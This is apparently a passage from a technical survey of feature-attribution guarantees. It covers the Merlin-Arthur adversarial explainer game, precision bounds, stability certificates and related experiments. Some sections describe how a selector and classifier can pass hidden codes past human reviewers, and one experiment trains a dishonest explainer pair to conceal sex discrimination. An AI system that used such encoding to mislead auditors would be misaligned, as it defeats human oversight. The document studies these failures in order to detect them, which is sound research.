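Using a modern generative model does not by itself solve the problem. In *Diffusion Models for Attribution*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) train a network to set the noise level for each pixel, adding as much noise as possible while the classifier still predicts the right class. They use a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, to estimate how much information about the original image remains at each pixel. This measures mutual information between the image and its noisy copy, not between selected features and the class. The diffusion model also does not fill in missing pixels with realistic content. The paper reports that less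 than 3% of pixel values are enough to reach the required confidence, compared with at least 13% for other methods. But the test copies the highest-scoring values into an image of pure noise, so part of this advantage could come from shapes that the selection creates.

### A generator that restores the water

A generator trained on the data can fail in the opposite direction. Wäldchen and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises ships only by the water around them. An explanation selects the ship and removes everything else. Because the training data shows ships only on water, the generator fills the water back in, and the classifier returns "ship". The ship then appears to determine the output, which hides the classifier's reliance on water. If horse photographs in a dataset often carry a tag naming their source, a generator may similarly add the tag to a picture of a horse, and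 a classifier that uses only the tag will pass the test.

The correlated bits have the same structure. Let x1 stand for the ship and x2 for the water, and let the classifier return x2. Given x1 = 1, conditional completion always sets x2 to 1, so x1 = 1 has precision 1 even though the classifier never uses x1. The data model is exactly right here. If ships were always on water, the ship would predict the output, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the classifier responds to ships.

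Wäldchen and colleagues are mainly concerned with correlations that hold in the dataset but not in the world. Suppose 99% of ships in the training images are on water, but only 80% of ships in the images the classifier is later used on. A generator that reproduces the training data gives the ship a precision of 99% instead of the true 80%. Neither more draws from the generator nor a test set from the same source would expose the error, because both contain the same bias. Replacing the background with random noise would expose it, because the water would disappear and the output would probably change.

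Independent noise breaks real correlations between features, while a generative model can preserve correlations that exist only in its training data, so neither is safer in general. Turan (2023), in *Extending Merlin-Arthur Classifiers for Improved Interpretability*, concludes that a user who relies on a generative model to fill in features still has to trust it. As of 2024, Wäldchen and colleagues knew of no approach that bounds the quality of such models.

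### Hiding information during training

One way to avoid filling in missing features is to train a network that accepts inputs without them. Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta tried this with Connect Four, where two players drop coloured pieces into a grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four wins. They hid the colours of some pieces but not their positions, so the input always showed which moves were legal.

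They trained three agents by self-play. One always saw every colour. At each turn, the other two could not see the colours of a random share of the pieces, up to 50% for one (PI-50) and up to 100% for the other (PI-100). They then tested all three agents with full information, over 1,000 games against each strength of a tree-search program. The last column shows how many of the 41 moves in a perfectly played game each agent would have chosen.

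| Agent | Wins against 500 simulations | Wins against 2,000 simulations | Perfect moves out of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 97% | 91% | 39 |
| PI-50 | 79% | 50% | 39 |
| PI-100 | 68% | 33% | 29 |

Learning to handle missing colours clearly reduced playing strength, but the authors still could not beat PI-50 themselves. They used it for the main comparison.

For these agents, the value function can be computed without completions. For a set S of pieces, v(S) is the probability that the agent assigns to its preferred move when it sees only the colours in S. The team estimated Shapley values from about 26,500 random orders of the pieces, and for PI-50 used only the part of each order with at least half of the colours visible. They calculated that this keeps the error below 0.01 with 99% confidence. A piece's contributions can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, but the team's formula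 assumes that they span a range of 1, so the error bound at that confidence should be 0.02.

Connect Four also offers something close to a correct attribution, because when a move wins the game, the pieces it joins into a line of four are presumably the reason for choosing it. The team collected 500 such positions in which the agent's confidence in the winning move was at least 90%, and checked whether the three highest-scoring pieces belonged to the line. Shapley sampling generally found at least two of the line's pieces in at least 75% of positions. Gradients and several fast heuristics did considerably better.

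In the second test, explanation methods played each other. At each turn, a method explained the move that PI-50 preferred on the full board. PI-50 then chose its actual move after seeing only the half of the colours that the method had scored highest. Each pair of methods played 1,000 games, with draws counted as half a win. The conference slides give the win rates.

| Source of the visible colours | Against the full board | Against DeepShap | Against random selection |
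|---|---|---|---|
| DeepShap, a fast approximation of SHAP | 26% | – | 87% |
| Guided Backprop, a modified gradient | 25% | 50% | 86% |
| Rate-distortion method | 29% | 50% | 85% |
| Gradient | 22% | 43% | 82% |
| DeepTaylor, which passes relevance back through the layers | 23% | 43% | 81% |
| LRP, a related method | 17% | 39% | 81% |
| SmoothGrad, an average of gradients at noisy inputs | 11% | 26% | 68% |
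| Random selection | 7% | 13% | – |

The top three methods perform too similarly to rank, but all of them select far more useful pieces than random selection does. The rate-distortion method does as well as any other in the tournament, yet it was worse than Shapley sampling at finding the winning line. When it could select only a few pieces, it often chose ones that led the agent to the right move for a different reason. So features can preserve a decision without being the ones that produced it, even when nobody has to fill in the missing information.

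The experiment also shows that training on partial inputs is not enough. When more than half of the colours were missing, PI-100's output was essentially random in many positions, and including those cases made the Shapley values less accurate. The authors suspect that the training objective did too little to make the agent spread its probability evenly when it could not know the best move.

Connect Four is also unusually well suited to this approach. A random arrangement of pieces can be a valid position, whereas hiding random pixels in a photograph removes little information, because the neighbouring pixels reveal them. The paper describes extending the approach to real-world tasks as difficult and recommends the set-up mainly for evaluating attribution methods. For classifiers trained on partial inputs, it suggests adding an "I don't know" answer that is penalised less than a wrong one,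 so that the task is well defined even when almost all of the input is hidden.

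## Training the classifier and the explainer against an adversary

An alternative to hiding random parts of the input during training is to train the classifier together with the program that selects the features, and to show the classifier only those features. The classifier then certainly bases its answer on them. They may still be uninformative, because the two programs can learn a code in which the choice of features signals the class. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore add a third program that tries to exploit such codes, and derive a lower bound on precision from how often it succeeds on test data.

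### Codes between selector and classifier

In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained a selector and a classifier together. The selector picks passages from a review, and the classifier predicts the sentiment from those passages alone. The selector gets no labels showing which passages are right. Training rewards the pair for correct predictions and for short, coherent passages.

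A classifier can be accurate even when the passages it receives are uninformative. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) give a simple counterexample in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*. The selector predicts the class from the full text, then selects the first word if the class is 0 and the last word if it is 1. The classifier can then identify the class every time from the word's position alone. The selector could also use punctuation, selecting a full stop for positive reviews and a comma for negative ones.

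Wäldchen and colleagues describe a similar code for photographs of boats and islands, all of which show both sea and sky. The selector shows the classifier a patch of sea if the photo is of a boat and a patch of sky if it is of an island. The classifier answers "boat" to sea and "island" to sky, and is always right. But a photo that contains sea is equally likely to show a boat or an island, so the patch has a precision of 1/2. The selector's choice of patch identifies the class, whereas knowing only that the photo contains sea leaves one bit of uncertainty about it.

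People would notice a selector that always shows sea or sky, but a code between the selector and the classifier can be much harder to spot. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* that the two may exchange messages humans cannot perceive, so a classifier is not interpretable just because it is forced to work from selected text.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, describe such explanations as encoding the prediction. Their test, EVAL-X, passes the selected features to a separate classifier trained to predict the class from random subsets of the input. The random choice of features gives no information about the class, so this classifier learns that sea is equally common in both classes and can only guess. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of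 encoding*, say that an explanation encodes when the choice of features gives information about the class beyond what their values give. They prove that EVAL-X can rank an encoding explanation above a non-encoding one, and they propose a score, STRIPE-X, that penalises the extra information. Both scores depend on a learned estimate of how the class depends on part of the input, so a user has to trust that estimate, much as she would a generator.

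### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

An adversary can punish a code without any such estimate. Chang and colleagues introduced an adversarial selector for this purpose in 2019, but their theory assumed independent features and put no number on the information that the features carry. Wäldchen and colleagues supply the number. They take their names from the Merlin-Arthur protocol in complexity theory, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a verifier. The players are three programs:

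- Merlin, the helpful prover, selects features of an input that lead Arthur to its correct class.
- Morgana, the hostile prover, selects features of an input that lead Arthur to the wrong class.
- Arthur, the verifier, sees the features but not who sent them, and answers with a class or with "don't know".

Both provers must choose features that the input really contains. This is what breaks the code for boats and islands:

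1. Merlin sends sea for boats and sky for islands, and Arthur learns the code.
2. Morgana sends the sky from a photo of a boat, and Arthur answers "island".
3. Arthur learns to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky.
4. Merlin can no longer get correct answers this way and starts to send the boat or the island itself. Morgana cannot find a boat in a photo of an island.

The completeness error is the share of inputs for which Arthur fails to give the right class from Merlin's features. The soundness error is the share for which Morgana gets Arthur to state the wrong class. "Don't know" counts as a failure for completeness but not for soundness. An Arthur who always answers "don't know" therefore has a soundness error of zero, so a low soundness error means little unless the completeness error is also low.

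In training, Merlin's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that Arthur assigns to the correct class. Morgana's loss uses the combined probability of the correct class and "don't know". Merlin minimises the first loss and Morgana maximises the second, while Arthur minimises

(1 − γ) × Merlin's loss + γ × Morgana's loss.

The weight γ lies between 0 and 1. Wäldchen and colleagues generally set it above 0.5 to favour soundness. The provers can be neural networks that output a mask, or optimisers that search for the best mask for each input separately.

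Games of this kind are hard to train and may not settle into a stable state, but the guarantee doesn't require one. It applies to any snapshot of the three programs once someone has measured its error rates, just as test accuracy applies to any trained classifier however the training went. The errors should be measured on data that wasn't used to choose the snapshot, or the chosen snapshot will look better than it is.

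### What a perfect Morgana would prove

Theorem 2.7 of Wäldchen and colleagues covers two classes, −1 and 1, and inputs that each have exactly one true class c(x). Merlin's strategy M is fixed and arbitrary, and M(x) denotes the features that Merlin selects from input x. Arthur fails on x if he does not return c(x) when he sees M(x), or if Morgana can find features of x for which he returns the opposite class. Let ε_M be the probability of failure when Arthur plays as well as possible against a Morgana who finds every weakness. Then there is a set D′ of inputs such that

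- a random input belongs to D′ with probability at least 1 − ε_M;
- within D′, Merlin's features have precision 1.

To prove this, let D′ be the inputs on which the best Arthur does not fail. Suppose y and x are both in D′, and x contains the features M(y) but belongs to the other class. Arthur returns c(y) for those features, because he does not fail on y. But Morgana could show him the same features from x, and he would return the wrong class. He therefore fails on x, which contradicts the assumption that x is in D′.

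It is tempting to conclude that precision over all inputs is at least 1 − ε_M. A dataset of fish and fruit shows that this is false. Each class has seven images:

| Class | Six images with one object each | The seventh image |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | one of six different fish | all six fruits |
| 1 | one of six different fruits | all six fish |

Merlin shows a fish for class −1 and a fruit for class 1 whenever the image contains one. Arthur answers −1 to any fish and 1 to any fruit. This strategy works for the twelve images with a single object but fails for the two crowded images, where Merlin has nothing suitable to show and Morgana can use any of the six objects to fool Arthur. The failure rate is 2/14 = 1/7.

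Yet none of Merlin's features carries any information about the class. For example, the trout appears in two images, its own in class −1 and the crowded one in class 1, so its precision is 1/2 and its mutual information with the class is zero. The theorem still holds because D′ consists of the twelve images with one object, and among these the trout does determine the class. Dropping the crowded image in class 1 removes the counterexample for all six fish.

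### Asymmetric feature correlation

The fish-and-fruit code works because the fish are spread over six images in one class and crowded into one image in the other. Wäldchen and colleagues call this asymmetric feature correlation and measure it by a number κ. For a class l and a set F of features, consider only the inputs that contain at least one feature from F. For each feature z in F, let

κ_l(z, F) = (share of these inputs in the other class that contain z) / (share of these inputs in class l that contain z).

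For the six fish and l = −1, the only such input in class 1 contains every fish, so the numerator is 1. Six inputs in class −1 contain a fish, and each fish appears in one of them, so the denominator is 1/6 and the ratio is 6.

κ is the average, over these class-l inputs, of the largest ratio among each input's features, maximized over the choice of class l and set F. For fish and fruit κ is 6, and with n kinds of each it would be n. At n = 99 the code would fail on only 1% of images, even though every feature would be uninformative about the class.

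κ can be no larger than the number of different features in a single input. If the features are cut-outs of one fixed size and shape, this number is roughly the number of pixels. If any subset of d pixels counts as a feature, it is about 2^d, and Wäldchen and colleagues construct a dataset in which κ does grow exponentially with d.

### A bound from measured error rates

Theorem 2.11 applies to all inputs and to imperfect players. Its ingredients are:

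- ε_c, the completeness error in the class where it is higher;
- ε_s, the soundness error in the class where it is higher;
- B, the probability of the more common class divided by that of the rarer one;
- κ, the asymmetric feature correlation;
- α, the relative success rate of Morgana. Among inputs that contain one of Merlin's successful features for class l, it compares how often Morgana gets Arthur to say l when l is wrong with how often Merlin does so when l is right, and takes the lower value of the two classes.

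Merlin's average precision is then at least

1 − ε_c − (κ ε_s / α) / (1 − ε_c + κ ε_s / (α B)).

For balanced classes and equally strong provers (B = 1 and α = 1), the formula is easy to reconstruct. At least 1 − ε_c of the inputs in class l contain a feature that Merlin uses to convince Arthur of that class. At most about ε_s of the inputs in the other class contain one, because Morgana could use any such input to fool Arthur. For these features as a group, the odds that an input containing one belongs to the wrong class are therefore at most about ε_s / (1 − ε_c). The odds for a single feature can be higher, but on average by no more than a factor of κ, which gives κ ε_s / (1 − ε_c). The fraction in the bound converts these odds to a probability. The remaining ε_c allows for inputs on which Merlin fails to convince Arthur, whose features could be uninformative.

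Suppose Arthur fails on 5% of Merlin's selections and Morgana fools him on 2% of inputs. The table shows what these error rates guarantee when the classes are balanced and the provers are equally strong.

| κ | Precision at least | Mutual information at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.63 bits |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.23 bits |
| 39 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 100 | 0.27 | no guarantee |

The same measurements can therefore certify most of a bit of information or none, depending on κ, which nobody has measured. The general limit on κ does not help much. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has up to 784 cut-outs of a fixed size, so the limit allows κ to be as high as 784. At that value, guaranteeing a precision of 0.9 would require Morgana to succeed on at most one image in about 15,700.

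The bound is tight for the fish-and-fruit code when there are many kinds of each. With n kinds, it gives 1/2 − 1/(n + 1), and the true precision is 1/2. Elsewhere it can be loose. Let Merlin be the selector from the three-bit example, which shows x1 except at (1,0,0), where it shows x2 = 0, and let Arthur answer only when shown x1. Both kinds of error then occur only at (1,0,0), one of the five inputs with output 0, so ε_c = ε_s = 1/5 and B = 5/3. The proof uses κ only for features with which Merlin succeeds, and here each class has one such feature, so we can take κ = 1. The input (1,0,0) lowers the bound twice, once through each error, and the bound is 0.58, while the true average precision is 0.875.

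The error rates in the table are estimates. With 1,000 test inputs per class, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that every true error is at most 0.047 above its measured value. The errors in the table could then be as high as 0.097 and 0.067, which lowers the guaranteed precision for κ = 1 from 0.93 to 0.83 and leaves no guarantee for κ = 10. With 10,000 inputs per class, the margin shrinks to 0.015. These bounds assume that the test data come from the distribution the user cares about.

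### How strong Morgana has to be

κ and α enter the bound only as the ratio κ/α, so a Morgana who succeeds a tenth as often as Merlin does as much damage to the guarantee as a tenfold increase in κ. A weak Morgana makes Arthur look sound when he is merely untested.

For small tables, Morgana can try everything. A dataset with 14 columns has 9,908 sets of at most seven columns, which a computer can check for every row. For images this is impossible. Suppose Morgana tries n features at random out of the K that an input contains, and only one of them fools Arthur. The chance of finding it is n/K, which is tiny for images. (The appendix of the paper prints this fraction upside down.)

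Morgana has two advantages. Only features that Merlin also uses matter for α, and Morgana's search needs to succeed only about as often as Merlin's. Wäldchen and colleagues argue that α should be close to 1 in practice if Morgana runs an algorithm at least as powerful as Merlin's.

They also construct a case where this fails. Each image in class −1 has k non-zero pixels whose values sum to a fixed number s. Each of these images has a partner in class 1, which contains the same k pixels among many other non-zero ones. For class −1, Merlin shows all k non-zero pixels. For class 1, he shows any k + 1 of them. Arthur checks whether he has k + 1 pixels or a sum of s, and he is always right. The features for class −1 are uninformative, since the partner images contain them too. But to exploit this, Morgana has to find k pixels that sum to s in a class 1 image, which is the NP-hard subset-sum problem.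 Merlin's task is trivial because the class −1 images have no other non-zero pixels.

Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that regulators could require a company to use a Merlin-Arthur classifier for hiring, for example, and that an auditor could test its soundness with its own Morgana. The company's past decisions would serve as the true classes. The audit is informative only if the auditor's Morgana is about as capable as the company's Merlin.

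### Hiding a sensitive feature

Wäldchen and colleagues tested whether a dishonest Arthur and Merlin could conceal discrimination. They took census records and removed marital status and relationship, which are closely linked to sex. They then trained Arthur to accept only men, with Merlin showing a single feature per person, and used a penalty β to discourage Merlin from showing the person's sex.

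| Soundness required | Penalty β | What Merlin shows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | 0 | sex | open discrimination |
| no | 3.5 | education for men, working hours for women | hidden discrimination |
| yes, at least 90% | 3.5 | sex, despite the penalty | open discrimination |
| yes, at least 90% | 10 | other features | completeness rate falls to 45% |

The second row uses the same kind of code as the sea-and-sky example. Everyone has an education and working hours, so the explainer can show either one, and its choice reveals the person's sex. Morgana can swap the two features. Once the team required soundness, the classifier and explainer could either show the feature they used or stop discriminating.

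For comparison, the team tested six post-hoc methods, including Integrated Gradients and a fast version of SHAP, on an ordinary classifier. For each method, they trained a network to predict sex while keeping the score of one feature low. The networks reached about 98% accuracy, compared with 75% for a network without access to the feature, but the scores barely reflected their reliance on it.

When the team restored the marital status and relationship features, the classifier and explainer hid sex under a penalty of 10 and still achieved 71% completeness, mostly by showing the relationship feature. This does not violate the theorem, because relationship is informative about sex. The theorem guarantees that the features are informative, but people still have to decide whether using them is acceptable.

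### Checking the bound on digits

Wäldchen and colleagues compared the bound with the true precision on two pairs of MNIST digits, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9. They varied the number of pixels, k, that the provers could show. Small features recur in enough of these images to count how many images with a given feature belong to each class. One feature of a 4 appeared in 13 images, all 4s, and one feature of a 2 appeared in 16, all 2s.

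The measured precision was above the bound in every setting, and close to it for large masks. The bound dropped sharply for very small masks, partly because Arthur tended to give up on one of the two digits, and the bound uses the worse class. Results also varied more between the ten training runs when masks were small. The bound was closest to the measured precision when both provers were optimisers or both were networks. It was too pessimistic when Merlin was a network and Morgana an optimiser, because Merlin had to generalise from the training images while Morgana could search each test image afresh.

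These comparisons assume that κ and α are small constants, and the authors count the results as evidence that they are. The results do support this, because if κ were large and Merlin had learned to exploit it, the measured precision would have fallen below the bound. But they cover only the features that these particular Merlins found on two pairs of digits, so they don't show that κ is small for MNIST as a whole, let alone for photographs.

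A further experiment with the digits 1 to 5 shows the effect of Morgana. Without Morgana, the classification error stayed low even for small masks, although the features themselves left more uncertainty about the class as the masks shrank. The gap between this error and this uncertainty is a lower bound on the information conveyed by the choice of pixels, which would be one bit in the sea-and-sky example. With Morgana and a soundness error below 5%, the gap fell to zero and the classification error rose for small masks, as it should when a few pixels are not enough to tell the digits apart.

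### Is a large κ hard to exploit?

Even if a dataset has a large κ, a dishonest Merlin and Arthur still have to find the features that realise it. Wäldchen (2023) proves in *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* that this is computationally hard in the worst case. The pair wants features with the lowest possible average precision that keep both error rates below given limits, and unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm always finds them.

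The proof uses the problem of finding the k vertices of a network that have the most connections among themselves. It turns the network into a dataset as follows:

1. Each vertex becomes an input outside the class.
2. Each connection becomes two inputs inside the class, and these two share two features. The honest feature appears nowhere else and has precision 1. The deceptive feature also appears in the inputs for the two vertices that the connection joins, so it has precision 1/2.
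3. The limit on completeness errors is so low that Arthur must accept everything that Merlin sends. The limit on soundness errors allows Morgana to fool him on k inputs.

Merlin can then use deceptive features only for connections among some k vertices. If k = 3, a triangle in the network lets him deceive on three connections, while a chain of three vertices lets him deceive on only two. Finding the best deception therefore solves the original problem.

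If the Dense-vs-Random conjecture also holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can always get within a factor better than about m^(1/8) of the greatest possible deception, where m is the number of features. This factor grows slowly and is 5.6 for a million features. With that many features, if the greatest deception would lower the average precision to 0.5, the result does not rule out an algorithm that always lowers it to about 0.91.

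Wäldchen acknowledges that the result does not yet rule out deception. The possible deception can exceed what the error rates suggest by a factor of order m, so a barrier of m^(1/8) covers only a small part of that gap. Worst-case hardness is also weak evidence about any given dataset. Classification, for example, is NP-hard in the worst case, yet people routinely train classifiers. In the fish-and-fruit dataset, κ is large and the way to exploit it is obvious. The paper still concludes that Merlin's features "will be far from uninformative", a stronger claim than a worst-case theorem can support.

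A second obstacle is that the pair must learn its code from training data and use it on new inputs. An intricate set of pixels that happens to be concentrated in a few training images is unlikely to follow the same pattern in the test set. This argument is plausible, but nobody has derived a bound from it.

### Two other kinds of adversary

Yu and colleagues use a different adversary, a second classifier that receives whatever the selector leaves out. Training rewards the selector when this classifier does badly. If the selector picks only a comma, the informative words are left over and the adversary can use them to predict the label. For a negative review of a beer's appearance, a selector trained without this adversary picked a full stop, "looks" and "no" twice, while the full system picked "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

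The fish-and-fruit code also defeats this adversary. Once the selector shows the only fish in an image, nothing is left to classify, so the adversary succeeds only on the two crowded images. An information bound for this set-up would therefore need κ too. Wäldchen and colleagues also construct four film reviews in which one word flips the meaning of another. Each selected passage occurs once in each class, so its presence in a review carries no information about the class. Yet the selector's choice of passage always reveals the class, even though the remaining text gives no information about it.

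In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two agents argue before a judge who hears both. Here, Arthur would see Merlin's and Morgana's features together. Wäldchen and colleagues give a counterexample that we can picture as a ring of inputs with alternating classes. Each input shares one feature with its left neighbour and another with its right neighbour, so every feature occurs once in each class and has precision 1/2.

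Merlin always shows the feature that an input shares with its left neighbour. If Arthur sees only that feature, he knows that the input is the right-hand one of the two that contain it. If Morgana adds the other feature, the two together identify the input. Arthur is never wrong, whatever Morgana does, although no feature is informative. In the Merlin-Arthur game, the same strategy fails. Morgana shows the feature that the input shares with its right neighbour, and Arthur, who sees nothing else, returns the neighbour's class. With such features, the lowest error rate that Merlin and Arthur can achieve for both completeness and soundness is 1/3. The Merlin-Arthur bound therefore depends on Arthur sometimes having to answer from Morgana's features alone.

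### Larger images and language models

Selecting pixels does not scale well, so *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025) replaces pixels with concepts. A pretrained model first describes the image by a list of scores, such as how well the image matches each word in a fixed vocabulary. The provers then select a few of these scores, 32 for real photographs and 12 for the synthetic CLEVR-Hans scenes, and Arthur classifies from them. The table compares this method with the pixel version and with a standard image classifier (ResNet).

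| Dataset | Pixels: completeness rate | Pixels: soundness error | Concepts: completeness rate | Concepts: soundness error | ResNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 100 kinds of object | 15.3% | 3.7% | 83.3% | 0.01% | 81.5% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 kinds of object | 35.1% | 0.4% | 67.0% | 0.06% | 76.0% |
| COCOLogic, photographs with logical rules | 42.6% | 2.3% | 75.4% | 2.1% | 65.8% |
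| CLEVR-Hans3, three classes | 96.6% | 0.01% | 98.9% | 0% | 97.9% |
| CLEVR-Hans7, seven classes | 97.6% | 0.1% | 97.9% | 0% | 98.7% |

On real photographs, the game barely worked without concepts, but with them it competes with ordinary classifiers. The gain over ResNet on CIFAR-100 and COCOLogic comes partly from CLIP, a large model trained on images and captions, which supplies the concept scores. A nonlinear classifier on a sparser version of CLIP's concepts, without any provers, reached 79.3%, 69.0% and 70.1% on the three photograph datasets.

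Turan and colleagues also tested whether the game discourages shortcuts. They used CLEVR-Hans, where an irrelevant attribute such as the colour of a cube correlates with a class in the training data but not in the test data. With 1% clean examples in the training set, the concept game reached 97.1% on three classes and 94.7% on seven, against 94.8% and 92.7% for the nonlinear classifier without provers. With no clean examples, the game was slightly worse on three classes, at 94.2% against 95.0%. An adversary that works with the same biased data cannot reveal a correlation that has no exceptions in that data.

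The tiny soundness errors do not certify that the explanations carry information about the class. The theorem covers two classes, so applying it here requires comparing a single class with all the others. For one class in a hundred, the initial uncertainty is only 0.08 bits, and the bound on mutual information is positive only if the guaranteed precision is above 99%. A completeness rate of 83% caps that guarantee at about 83% for a typical class, even with κ = 1 and no soundness errors. Turan and colleagues therefore treat the theory as motivation and do not calculate the bound. They say that κ and α cannot in general be estimated from data, and that precision cannot be measured directly for continuous scores like CLIP's, which almost never repeat. Their Morgana is a small network rather than a search through all selections, so a stronger adversary might find more errors.

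*Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) applies the game to retrieval-augmented generation, where a language model answers questions using documents found by a search. Arthur is the language model. Merlin gives him a context that supports the correct answer, and Morgana gives him a misleading one. Parcalabescu, a co-author, explains on Aleph Alpha's website that Morgana cuts the relevant evidence out of the text. Arthur has to answer when Merlin supplied the context and abstain when Morgana did, without knowing which of them it came from. A model that answers from memory, or from an irrelevant cue that remains after the cut, fails this test even if its answer is correct.

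In this version both provers use an existing explanation method to choose their changes to the text. This is harmless for Merlin, because the theorems hold for any strategy he uses. But if the method overlooks the cue that Arthur relies on, Morgana will not exploit that cue, and the measured soundness error will be too low.

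## Certifying that an explanation is stable

Researchers can already certify, for large networks and any attribution method, that the prediction made from the selected features does not flip when the classifier is given more of the input. This guarantee is weaker than a proof of sufficiency or the Merlin-Arthur bound, but proofs of sufficiency take hours on a network with 17 million parameters, and the Merlin-Arthur bound depends on a κ that nobody has measured for photographs.

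Many explanations are not stable. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) gives the example of a photograph that a Vision Transformer, a common type of image network, classifies as a goldfish. The network still classifies it as a goldfish when given only the quarter of the image with the highest SHAP scores, but adding one more patch changes the classification to axolotl.

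Xue and colleagues set hidden features to zero and distinguish four properties of a set of selected features:

- It is consistent if the classifier gives the same class to the selected features as to the full input.
- It is stable if the class stays the same whichever other features the classifier also sees.
- It is incrementally stable with radius r if this holds for up to r additional features.
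- It is decrementally stable with radius r if hiding up to r unselected features from the full input does not change the class.

When 16 of an image's 64 patches are selected, there are 2^48 possible sets of patches to add, far too many to check. The certificates therefore cover only the two versions with a radius.

### Multiplicative smoothing

Xue and colleagues replace the classifier h with a smoothed classifier f, which averages the class probabilities that h gives to randomly masked copies of the input. Each mask leaves a given feature visible with probability λ.

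If the masks hid each of 64 patches independently, computing f exactly could take 2^64 runs of h. Xue and colleagues avoid this by giving each patch a fixed offset and generating all masks from one random shift. With 64 possible shifts and λ = 1/8, each patch is visible in 8 of the 64 masks, and averaging h over those 64 masks gives f exactly.

This also explains the guarantee. If the classifier gets to see one more patch, at least 56 of the 64 masked copies stay the same. The average probability of any class therefore changes by at most 8/64, which is λ. With r more patches it changes by at most λr, so f is Lipschitz with respect to masking. A flip requires the leading class to lose its advantage over a rival, and this advantage shrinks by at most 2λr. The certified radius is therefore

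r = (p1 − p2) / (2λ),

where p1 and p2 are the two highest class probabilities that f gives when it sees only the selected features. For example, if they are 0.85 and 0.05 and λ = 1/8, the radius is 3.2, so no three additional patches can flip the prediction. The same formula gives the decremental radius if f sees the full input.

Ordinary randomized smoothing adds noise instead of multiplying by a mask. Adding noise to the mask would make some of its zeros nonzero, so h would receive features that should be hidden.

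Since p1 − p2 is at most 1, the radius cannot exceed 1/(2λ), and nothing can be certified if λ is above 1/2. The table applies this bound to 64 patches with 16 selected. Its last column gives the number of runs of an ordinary classifier needed to try every addition up to that radius.

| λ | Selected patches visible per mask, on average | Largest possible radius | Share of the image | Runs for a direct check |
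|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 8 | 1 patch | 1.6% | 49 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 2 patches | 3.1% | 1,177 |
| 1/8 | 2 | 4 patches | 6.3% | 213,053 |
| 1/16 | 1 | 8 patches | 12.5% | 465 million |

For a radius of one patch, a direct check takes fewer runs than smoothing and applies to the original classifier. Smoothing saves computation only at larger radii, where h has to classify from very few patches. Full stability is out of reach. It would follow if both radii were at least 24, half the number of unselected patches, but that requires a λ of at most 1/48. At that λ, masks would show, on average, a third of one selected patch.

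### Certified radii in practice

Xue and colleagues tested a Vision Transformer and ResNet50 on ImageNet, and the language model RoBERTa on the sentiment of tweets. They fine-tuned each network on masked inputs and selected features with LIME, SHAP, gradients or Integrated Gradients.

A post on the blog DebugML reports that with λ = 1/8 and the top quarter of SHAP scores, about 20% of 2,000 images had a consistent explanation with an incremental radius of at least 1% of the image. One patch is 1.6% of the image, so at most about a fifth of the explanations had a certificate that covered even one additional patch. Decremental radii were larger, because the network is more confident when most of the image is visible.

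The true radii are probably much larger than the certified ones. On 250 images, an attack that searched for additions that flip the prediction often found none until the additions covered up to half of the image, although it may have missed smaller ones.

Accuracy fell as λ decreased, most sharply for ResNet50. Xue and colleagues call the drop small, but a later paper with two of the same authors describes it as severe.

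### Soft stability

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) measures an explanation's stability rate at radius r, which is the share of all additions of up to r features that leave the prediction unchanged. To estimate this rate, the Stability Certification Algorithm (SCA) draws N of these additions uniformly at random, runs the classifier on each, and counts how often the prediction stays the same.

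By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ if

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

150 draws are enough to estimate how often the prediction stays the same to within 0.1, with 90% confidence. In an example from an earlier draft of *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, the prediction stayed the same in 96.7% of 150 additions of up to four patches, so the true rate is at least 86.7% with 90% confidence. This guarantee applies to the original classifier, without smoothing.

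Jin and colleagues also use SCA to certify what they call hard stability, where no addition within the radius flips the prediction. If 22 random additions all leave the prediction unchanged, then with 90% confidence at most 10% of additions flip it. Unlike multiplicative smoothing, this does not rule out an addition that flips the prediction. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates are statistical and may be insufficient in some high-stakes settings.

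The difference can matter even when only one patch changes the prediction. Suppose 49 of 196 patches are selected, as in the paper's experiments, and one of the other 147 flips the prediction whenever it is visible. The stability rate at radius 4 is still 97%, because few sets of four added patches include that one. Testing all 147 patches one at a time would certainly find it, and would take fewer runs than the 150 draws.

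The rate at radius 4 also depends little on smaller additions, because about 97% of the possible additions contain exactly four patches and fewer than one in 100,000 contains only one. Jin and colleagues mention the alternative of computing a separate rate for each size and reporting the lowest.

### Results on images and text

Jin and colleagues compared four attribution methods and a random selection on 2,000 ImageNet images and 10,653 tweets, keeping the top quarter of features. On images, LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates, followed by the gradient-based methods, and all of them beat random selection. On tweets, the methods were hard to distinguish. SCA gave useful guarantees even for additions of 100 patches, over half of the image, while the smoothing certificates covered additions of at most 1/(2λ) patches. For small additions to tweets, smoothing with λ = 1/8 could be competitive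 with SCA.

An explanation can have a high stability rate without being consistent. SCA compares each prediction with the one made from the selected features, and that prediction may differ from the one for the full image. If the network classifies the selected patches of a goldfish image alone as an axolotl, the explanation can be very stable and still explain the wrong class.

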